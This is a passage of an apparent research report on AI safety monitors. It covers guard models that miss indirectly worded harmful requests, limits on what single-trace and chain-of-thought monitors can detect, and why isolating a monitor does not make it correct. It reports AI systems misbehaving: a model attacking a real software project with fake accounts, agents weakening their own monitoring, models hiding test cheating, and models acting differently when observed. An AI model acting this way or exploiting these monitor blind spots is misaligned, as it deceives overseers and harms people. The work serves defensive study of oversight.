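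$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 R(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

A monitor's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every harmful request above every harmless one gives 1.

AUROC averages recall equally over all false-positive rates, including rates of 30% or 80% that no operator would accept. Rates up to 1% make up only a hundredth of the range, so a monitor that caught nothing below a 1% false-positive rate and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting recall separately for each family of attacks, at a stated low false-positive rate. They studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and found cases where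 AUROC was high but recall on a family was low.

AUROC also pools harmful requests that matter to different degrees. On indirect requests, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92, and its recall was 45% overall, 71% on requests the model refused, and 22% on those it answered. Neither AUROC nor overall recall shows the difference between refused and answered requests.

The wording of the test sets makes this worse. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect on Karne's scale, and the rest were direct or blunt. On the blunt versions, six of the seven monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.98. A developer who tests a monitor on the originals therefore tests it almost entirely on requests that monitors handle well and Gemma mostly refuses.

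### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne proposes that Gemma and the monitors share a shortcut of treating blunt wording as evidence of harm, so softer wording makes the model more likely to answer a request and the monitor less likely to flag it.

Part of the evidence comes from a direction in the model's activations, found by subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. A request's position along this direction is its harm reading, which Karne measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary prompts. Among requests that Gemma refused, the average reading rose from 3.1 for indirect wording to 4.9 for blunt wording. Among those it answered, the average stayed between 1.2 and 1.5. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer version, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 from the blunt version to the softest one it answered.

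Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to this same reading, so it lets through most of what Gemma answers. The guard models don't use Gemma's activations, but a similar reading inside Qwen3Guard also fell on the same 344 requests, by 2.1 standard deviations of Qwen3Guard's own reading.

These are only correlations, so Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, which is known as steering. Using half of the requests, Karne calculated the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one. Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered and added some or all of that change to the guard's activations, leaving the text unchanged. The table gives the share of those requests that the guard flagged. A push of 1 adds the full average change.

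| Size of push | Indirect-to-blunt change | Same change, harm direction removed | Change measured on harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Random pushes of the same size had almost no effect, so the guard was not just reacting to the size of the disturbance. The change measured on harmless prompts, which came from rewrites of 450 ordinary requests, worked nearly as well as the original even though it contained no harmful subject matter. This is good evidence that a feature tied to bluntness influences the guard's verdict. Karne calls the result consistent with the proposed mechanism rather than proof of it, because the test covered one guard and the experiment may not have removed every direction that carries information about harm.

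Blunt wording alone does not seem to be enough for a monitor to flag a request. At the same threshold, Qwen3Guard flagged only 0.4% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words. Blunt wording probably leads a monitor to flag a request when its subject is already suspicious.

### Training a guard to ignore wording

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of data, using 450 of the harmful requests for training and keeping 197 for testing. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The first results column below covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The last column shows average recall on 24 other collections of harmful requests, which the guard had not seen.

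| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False alarms on indirect harmless requests | False alarms on XSTest | Recall on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful rewrites only | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Rewrites under both labels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Original wording plus hard negatives | 4% | 0% | 9.6% | 33% |
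| Rewrites under both labels plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Rewrites under both labels, matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording, together with ordinary harmless prompts, raised its recall from 24% to 42%. But alarming words appeared almost only in the harmful examples, so the guard also learned to treat them as signs of harm. Its false-alarm rate on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 13.7%.

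Training the guard on all three versions of each harmful request instead of the originals raised recall to 98%. But the harmless prompts were still ordinary ones, so nearly all the indirect requests in the training data were harmful. The guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16.1% of harmless requests worded that way.

Karne then put 450 harmless requests through the same rewriting process, so that every level of explicitness appeared under both labels. False alarms on indirect harmless requests fell to 1.1%, and recall remained at 89%. A looser threshold would not have achieved this, because the original guard caught only 68% of the same harmful requests even at a 10% false-positive rate.

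To reduce the remaining false alarms, a developer would normally add hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection designed to test whether models refuse too readily. Many of its prompts discuss dangerous subjects indirectly, and all are labeled "safe", so the guard learned to classify this style as safe. When Karne added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall fell to 4%.

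The damage was harder to see when Karne added the hard negatives to rewrites under both labels. Recall on new rewrites from the same source was 91%, slightly higher than without the hard negatives, so a developer who tested only on those would have concluded that the hard negatives did no harm. But average recall on the other collections fell from 55% to 44%, which erased the whole gain over the original guard, and recall on requests with persuasive framing fell from 36% to 4%.

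In the last mixture, Karne instead used matched negatives, which were 450 harmless requests containing alarming words, again at all three levels of explicitness. Karne also added distillation, a penalty applied when the guard's verdict probabilities on harmless examples differed from the original guard's. Together, these changes cut false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%, with little change in recall on answered requests, but they also reduced recall on requests with persuasive framing from 36% to 23%.

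As with the refusal phrases in other guards' training data, a style that appears under only one label becomes a signal for that label. A style that is equally common under both labels carries no information by itself, so the guard has to use something else. Increasing the number of harmless requests with alarming words from 450 to 1,500 brought no improvement. Using these requests in place of the ordinary harmless rewrites made the guard give near-maximum scores to between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts. Karne then had to raise the threshold so far that recall on answered requests fell to 40%.

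Llama Guard 3 gave broadly similar results. Rewrites under both labels raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to about 90%, but also its false alarm rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 30%. Matched negatives and distillation reduced the false alarm rate to 13%, which is still high for an operator whose users often ask harmless questions in alarming language.

### How far the explicitness results reach

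The evidence on activations and training comes from one monitored model, Gemma. Karne repeated the tests of the four guards with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard again had higher recall on the requests the model refused than on those it answered, but gpt-oss-safeguard's recall was almost equal on both. The best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only in a softer version. Both models have about 30 billion parameters, and a model with stronger safety training might answer far fewer of these requests.

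Every request was a single message in English. The model that wrote the rewrites refused to rewrite 29 of them, mostly about biology, so the study leaves out some of the most dangerous subjects. Gemma also ran without a system prompt and with its reasoning mode turned off, unlike many deployed models. Gemma answered 53% of the requests when they were worded indirectly, but the requests came from test sets, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it helps real users do harm.

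The same language model wrote most of the versions that Karne used for training and testing, so some of the increase in recall from 24% to 89% may come from learning that model's style. The much smaller increase on other collections, from 44% to 55%, is a better guide to what a developer could expect.

### When scores change their meaning

A threshold is useful only if a score means roughly the same thing on new inputs. Researchers often examine this through calibration. A guard is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

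$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of nine guards on 12 public test sets. Even the lowest averages were 14.4% for judging requests and 11.4% for judging replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, more than their accuracy justified.

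On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%. An F1 score that high implies an accuracy of at least 86%, so overconfidence can account for no more than about 14 points of the ECE. If both figures describe the same verdicts, WildGuard must often have been underconfident, whereas the guards are usually overconfident.

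Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining. Temperature scaling divides a guard's raw scores by a constant to moderate its confidence. Contextual calibration adjusts the scores according to how the guard judges an empty input. The second method reduced the average error of most guards on requests but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Neither method could close the gap that Karne found. With two labels, both methods adjust every score in the same way and keep the scores in the same order. Once the developer resets the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the monitor therefore flags exactly the same requests as before.

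Changes in harmless traffic affect the threshold too. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions and then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the monitored model. When Karne reset Qwen3Guard's threshold to flag 1% of a second collection of real conversations, where harmless prompts tended to score higher, its misses rose from 245 to 330 of the 344 requests. A false-positive rate of 1% and the recall reported with it are therefore specific to the traffic used to set the threshold.

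A probe's threshold can also become unreliable when the monitored model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the underlying model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main tests. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when they all shift together. *CorrectGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On new datasets, these models still ranked right verdicts above wrong ones well, but even the best-calibrated model's estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

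### Consistency across paraphrases

Guards that judge replies are also sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a language model to paraphrase replies and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict of each of six guards. The verdict changed for fewer than 1% of the replies a guard had confidently scored as safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe. As in Karne's experiment, rewording led guards to score harmful text as safe.

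The size of that difference is uncertain. Several of the percentages for unsafe replies are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that there were few unsafe replies. The language model that checked the paraphrases also made mistakes: on a standard test, between 64% and just over 90% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, depending on how strict the setting was. Some paraphrases may therefore have changed the meaning enough to deserve a different verdict.

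Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all paraphrases of a reply alike, using no new labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with safety scores $p_i$, they chose a common target $\hat{p}$ and minimised the average distance from it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-\hat{p}\right|$$

A guard that calls everything safe perfectly satisfies the objective of scoring paraphrases consistently. Training guards towards the mean score did make them drift towards "safe" and become less accurate. A target that discounts outliers worked better. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, this target moves down to around the 25th percentile. Training with it reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81% and improved accuracy in five of the six guards. Confidence became better calibrated in the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but worse calibrated in both Granite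 Guardian models.

The method needs no human labels, but it can only make a guard's existing scores more consistent across a set of paraphrases. If the guard already scores most versions of a harmful text as safe, the training target will also be safe, and training can make the guard miss a version it used to catch. The labels on Karne's rewrites prevent this by marking every version of a harmful request as unsafe, regardless of how the guard scored it before.

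## Which failures can a monitor not see, however well it is trained?

Better labels helped Karne's guard because the text of an indirect request still contained evidence of harm. Some failures leave no such evidence in the record of a single run. Suppose a company runs one assistant for many customers, and a customer asks which delivery address is on file. If a software fault has mixed up two customers' records, the assistant may reply with someone else's address, but the request and reply would look the same if the address were correct.

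### Failures that only a comparison reveals

Someone could find the leak by running the same request twice and changing only the other customer's data between runs. If the address in the reply changes, the reply depends on data that should not affect it. Computer scientists call such a requirement a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that it takes two runs to demonstrate a violation. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies the idea to safety monitors.

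In several behaviours that worry safety researchers, the failure lies in what the model would have done if one thing had been different. A model may behave differently when it sees signs that someone is observing it, or deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A sycophantic model gives a different verdict when the user holds a different opinion. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) identifies a similar problem with rules about an agent's reasons for using data. A single run can't break a rule that two runs must match, because any run matches itself.

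### The most that one trace can reveal

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of traces from clean runs and $P_1$ the distribution from runs with a violation. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one set of traces $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_A\,\left[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\right]$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no trace could come from both.

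Balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of two shares: the violating traces that a monitor flags and the clean traces that it passes. A monitor that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Xu shows that for any monitor that reads one trace,

$$\text{BA}\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

The proof is short. Let $A$ now be the set of traces that the monitor passes. It passes a clean trace with probability $P_0(A)$ and flags a violating one with probability $1-P_1(A)$, so

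$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\left[P_0(A)+1-P_1(A)\right]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\right]$$

The last bracket is the difference in probability for one particular set of traces, so it can't exceed the largest such difference over all sets, which is the total variation distance. A monitor that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of monitors that don't, so it can't do better than the best of them. A monitor reaches the bound if it passes exactly those traces that are more common in clean runs than in violating ones. The bound holds for monitors of any size, however they are trained.

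The best possible balanced accuracy is 50% at a distance of 0 and 60% at a distance of 0.2. The distance would be 0.2, for example, if a fifth of the leaks showed something obviously wrong, such as a blood type in place of an address, and the rest looked like the customer's own data. The best monitor would catch that fifth and pass every clean trace, so its balanced accuracy would be the average of 20% and 100%. At a distance of 1, every leak is recognisable and a perfect monitor is possible.

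The bound also limits recall. Balanced accuracy equals half of (1 + recall − false-positive rate), so recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the distance. A monitor that flags 1% of clean traces can catch at most 1% of leaks when the distance is 0, and at most 21% when it is 0.2.

A distance of 0 is a stronger condition than the lack of proof of a fault in a single trace. Any trace could come from a sound system or a faulty one, but the faulty one might produce it far more often. How much a monitor can detect therefore depends on the fault.

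### Three parts of the shortfall

A monitor can also score below the bound. Xu splits the distance from a perfect score into three parts:

$$1-\text{BA}=\underbrace{\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_H)}_{\text{knowledge}}+\underbrace{\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_H-\text{BA}\right)}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_H$ is the largest difference that a monitor with given background knowledge could use. The irreducible part comes from evidence missing from the trace. The knowledge part comes from facts that the monitor lacks but would need to interpret the trace. The utilisation part comes from evidence that the monitor could have used but didn't.

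If the distance is 0.2 and a monitor scores 50%, 40 points of its 50-point shortfall are irreducible. If the recognisable leaks show a blood type, the other 10 points are utilisation, since general knowledge is enough to tell that a blood type is not an address. If those leaks all show one particular customer's address, and nothing available to the monitor indicates that this address is significant, the 10 points are knowledge. Better training or instructions can reduce only the utilisation part, unless they also supply the missing facts.

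Xu measured these parts with 40 kinds of request for personal information, each with four interchangeable answers. For each test, a program drew two of the answers and chose at random which one belonged to the customer. Clean and leaked replies therefore had the same distribution, which made the distance between them 0. (Xu adopted this design after finding a bias in an earlier version that two language-model judges had approved.) To increase the distance, the program replaced some leaked answers with values from an unrelated field.

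The nine monitors ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a distance of 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. At a distance of 1, where every leak showed the wrong kind of value, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. General knowledge was enough to spot these leaks, so the whole average shortfall of 39 points was a failure to use available information (utilisation).

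Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a distance of 0, the same instruction left them at chance, as the bound requires. Xu concludes that most of the shortfall is not due to a lack of capability. The more capable models did not do obviously better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. The remaining 16 points may still reflect capability.

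Much of the shortfall seems to come from a faulty specification. The original prompt had a privacy monitor judge whether a session was safe to release but didn't describe what a leak might look like. The named models are also much weaker than the best systems of 2026, which may detect a misplaced blood type without being told to look for one, but even those systems would score 50% at a distance of 0.

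### Imagined and real second runs

Xu then tested whether a monitor could make up for the missing second run by imagining it. The comparison rule told monitors to block a reply if the stated value differed between the two runs and to approve it otherwise. The table gives average balanced accuracy at a distance of 0.

| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
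| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, whereas a random guess among four values would match 25% of the time. In 62% of cases, the models repeated the value they had already seen, and they nearly always approved the reply. When they invented a different value, the rule required them to block the reply, but they did so only 15% of the time. Xu also let the models answer that they could not verify the reply. They chose this answer 12.6% of the time, although it was correct in every case.

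A real second run helped much more when the prompt included a rule for using it. The combination also averaged 92.6% on traces from a real fault in server software. On sycophancy, it averaged 83.9%, but models ranged from 50% to 100%. Adding the rule lowered GPT-4o's sycophancy score from 99% to 89%. A developer who validates this method on leaks would therefore have to validate it again for sycophancy.

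### How many runs, and what to compare

Even two real runs can miss a leak, because the other customer's new data may happen to match the old. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely values and the monitor compares $k$ runs. The first run can show any value, and each of the other $k-1$ matches it with probability $1/n$, so all of them match with probability $n^{1-k}$. A monitor that flags any change in the value catches the remaining leaks and raises no false alarms:

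$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\left[(1-n^{1-k})+1\right]=1-\tfrac12\,n^{1-k}$$

With four possible values, this gives 50% for one run, 87.5% for two and 99.2% for four. When Xu told models to compare only the stated value, they scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four.

Detecting a difference takes more runs when the two conditions differ only in how often something happens. If a model chooses one of two actions 50% of the time when observed and 51% when unobserved, detecting the difference takes on the order of 10,000 runs in each condition. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many.

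The monitor must also know which part of the reply to compare. Xu added a passing mention of a second personal detail to the replies, and sometimes made that detail the leaked one.

| What the monitor compared | Leaks in the requested field caught | Leaks in the other detail caught | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested field | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

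Comparing everything causes false alarms because language models rarely word a reply the same way twice. Suppose a reply has $m$ parts, a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and each part varies harmlessly between runs with probability $q$, independently of the others. A monitor that compares $s$ parts then has

$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\left[1+\tfrac{s}{m}(1-q)^s\right]$$

Comparing more parts of a reply covers more of the possible leaks but also picks up more harmless differences. With $q$ at 10%, the best achievable score is about 67% for a reply with 10 parts and 52% for one with 100. No choice of how many parts to compare can beat these scores, but a developer can raise them by reducing $q$, for instance by comparing the facts in a reply instead of its wording.

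Repeated runs also require an operator to run the system again under changed conditions, which is difficult once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. If the model detects that a repeated run is a test, it can behave well during it. This is a particular problem for detecting models that behave differently when observed, because one run must contain no sign of observation. Xu tested only leaks and sycophancy, and describes the extension to sandbagging and awareness of testing as an analogy.

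### What the chain of thought adds

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor that reads it has more information. This extra input can't reduce the total variation distance, and it increases the distance if the model writes something different in violating runs. For example, a model that writes "the user seems sure, so I will agree" reveals sycophancy in a single run. In the case of the mixed-up addresses, the chain of thought would probably not help the monitor, because the model has no sign that the address belongs to someone else.

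The usefulness of the chain of thought therefore depends on how often models write down what influenced them. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant detail that tended to change the choice. In one version the detail was a passing remark, and in the other the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5, told exactly which detail to look for, read the reasoning.

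The monitor detected the influence in 62% of changed choices when the model was instructed to hide it, but in only 16% when the detail was a passing remark. The instructions tended to appear in the reasoning. When the system prompt told models to concentrate on practical factors, detection of the passing remarks fell to 5%, although the remarks changed almost as many choices as before. Results varied by task, and in a coding task the monitor detected 93% of the influences from passing remarks. For three of the seven models, the monitor received only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

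Emmons and colleagues suggested in 2025 that such failures may occur because the model doesn't need its written reasoning. It may settle on an answer internally and then write a justification. They argued that if a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the real influences should appear in the text. Duzan and Stickland found partial support for this. When they replaced the remark with a chain of facts that the model had to connect, detection rose from 12% to 51% on the choices they could convert this way.

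### Necessary reasoning that omits an influence

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly. In one task, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had to use a patient's details to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

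They then removed one detail at a time and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. If it succeeds in 50% of attempts with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never presented either as a factor in its reasoning, even though it needed that reasoning to reach the answer.

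Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had used its reasoning for other parts of the problem and taken the patient's sex into account separately at the end. They took reasoning written without the detail, stopped it where the answer had settled, and added the detail to the prompt without changing the reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, where the detail presumably shifted many steps slightly without becoming the subject of any of them.

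Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps mainly to the influence in question. This might be true of a long plan to deceive someone but not of a slight bias. They studied harmless tasks on models with at most 31 billion parameters, so we don't know how often dangerous behaviour meets this condition. Their method needs thousands of runs, and it can estimate only the minimum share of answers that the detail influenced, not identify which ones.

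Reasoning that a model needs may also be wrong, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out in a study of school mathematics. Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind reports that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible.

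### When nothing in the reasoning looks suspicious

A model may do something harmful without writing anything that shows bad intent. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Its reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated.

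*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools and tested several models. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning considered harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers added 16 clues that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked directly under the same conditions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

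Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's assessment of a separate incident involving the same model. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning would have appeared to justify it. This limit is weaker than the one in the address example, because the trace of the attack contained malicious code and fake accounts, which a monitor could flag regardless of the model's reasoning. If the chain of thought leads the monitor to treat the targets as simulated, it has made the monitor less accurate. The bound rules out this loss of accuracy only for a monitor that makes the best use of its input.

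Real monitors can detect far fewer failures than the evidence they see would allow. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a panel of three language models to grade security analyses written by other models. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by one model, it chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material probably contained enough evidence to grade the analyses.

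In a second experiment, Li and colleagues found that a monitor correctly identified, in all 22 cases, whether a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well. To show that the chain of thought helps, a developer has to compare monitors with and without access to it.

### Training for readable reasoning

Since training shapes what a model writes in its chain of thought, developers can also train it to be more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this without using a monitor's verdicts as reward, which could teach the model to evade that monitor. The model makes $n$ attempts at a prompt $x$, each with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, and receives the reward

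$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. If every attempt's reasoning makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero. On average, this estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. A penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code.

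The researchers first tried the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. One was a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it. The method raised a monitor's recall on the cheating from 1.4% to 37.4%, and its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 3.9%. Another was a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects, and recall on its denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The researchers also applied the method to a model without such damage. Monitors that used this model's reasoning to predict unsafe replies gained 3 to 11 percentage points in balanced accuracy on three safety benchmarks.

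The training also changed the models' behavior. The coding model cheated in 86% of cases before training and 27% after, so the rise in recall applies to a smaller and possibly different set of failures. Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

The reward also depends only on how well the reasoning predicts the output. Reasoning that clearly leads to one thyroid diagnosis can earn a high reward without mentioning that the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis. The method could therefore make a model's conclusions easier to predict without making the influences that Bürger and colleagues found any easier to see.

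## Why does isolating a monitor not make it correct?

Developers isolate a monitor so that the monitored model can't influence its verdicts. They may run it separately, keep its verdicts out of the model's training, or give it to a separate team. Each measure protects against a different kind of interference, but none changes what the monitor has learned. A monitor that misses indirectly worded requests will still miss them when it runs on an isolated server.

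### Running, training and management

Isolating a monitor at runtime means giving it its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and preventing the monitored model from writing to anything the monitor depends on. This includes the monitor's code, instructions, threshold and input records, and the channel that carries its alerts. Without this protection, an agent working on a company's software could disable the monitor, by accident or on purpose. Separate weights may also help because a model that checks its own work probably still has the same mistaken beliefs when it checks.

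An activation probe is only partly isolated in this sense. The monitored model can't edit the probe, but the probe's input is that model's internal activity. Updating the model can therefore shift the probe's scores, as Shire and Kim found.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, and then explicitly instructed its automatic reviewer to protect that monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). These instructions changed the reviewer's specification, which isolating the reviewer from the agents could not have done.

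Isolation in training means the monitor's verdicts never become part of the monitored model's reward. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 90 of those 100. If developers instead penalise whatever the monitor catches, and training removes exactly those behaviours, 10 bad runs remain and the monitor catches none of them. The model behaves better and the monitor is unchanged, but the monitor's recall has dropped from 90% to zero.

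OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar result. GPT-4o monitored the chain of thought of a reasoning model that was learning to write code that passes tests, and the researchers lowered the model's reward when GPT-4o detected an intention to cheat. The penalty reduced cheating, but the monitor detected almost none of the cheating that remained. The monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also read the code might have caught more. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

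Isolation in management means that one team builds the monitored model and another sets the monitor's rules and threshold. A product team deals with false alarms every day, while missed failures are rare and may not be discovered until much later. If that team also controls the threshold, it has a reason to loosen the monitoring. An outside audit extends this separation beyond the company.

A separate team may also know less about the system it oversees. McCann (2026) points out in *The Two Boundaries* that different teams usually maintain a system's capabilities and the controls on them, on different timetables. If the product team gives an agent a new tool in March and the monitoring team learns of it in June, the monitor's coverage has a gap for three months, even though nobody has tampered with the monitor.

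### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced a related problem more than fifty years ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that a hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. The solution was a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt to access data against a record of who may use it. It has to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be simple enough for people to verify.

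Running a monitor in isolation makes it tamper-proof almost by definition. It also helps meet the requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. If an agent can reach its tools only through a separate gateway that consults the monitor first, the agent can't skip the check. But if a request can reach a database by another route, the monitor can't check it, however well protected the monitor is.

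Timing also matters, because a reference monitor decides before the access takes place. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for a verdict. The monitor can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem, but the agent may already have acted by then. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss issues and flag legitimate activity, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

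Isolating a monitor makes it easier to verify but can't replace verification. Clark Weissman, a member of Anderson's panel, had helped design security controls for ADEPT-50, an early system for sharing a computer among many users. One of the design rules in his paper, *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, was to build the control mechanism as an isolated part of the system so that people could scrutinise it for correctness, completeness and reliability.

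They also needed something to compare the mechanism with. Anderson blamed much of the insecurity of existing systems on the lack of a model, meaning a precise statement of the security requirements that could also serve as a test for accepting the finished product. Attacking the system was no substitute. "Tiger teams" of experts who tried to break in could reveal flaws, but if they failed, the only safe conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. (Every known tiger team had succeeded so far.)

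A learned monitor is much harder to verify than a reference monitor. A reference monitor can enforce a short, exact rule, such as that someone with a Secret clearance may not open a Top Secret file, and an engineer can check the code against that rule. A guard model has billions of learned parameters, and its specification contains words such as "harmful", so there is no exact rule to check it against.

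Even a fully verified reference monitor can give the wrong answer. If a clerk records the wrong clearance for a user, the monitor will enforce that clearance every time. Verification shows that the monitor follows its rules, but someone still has to make sure that the rules and records are right.

### A mistaken monitor and a corrupted one

The argument that isolation can't make a monitor correct is short. Let $f(x)$ be the verdict that the monitor gives on input $x$ at the end of its training, and let $g(x)$ be the correct verdict. The monitor's errors are the set

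$$E=\{x : f(x)\neq g(x)\}$$

Perfect isolation guarantees that the deployed monitor still computes $f$, so it makes exactly the errors in $E$. The guarantee would hold even if $f$ passed everything.

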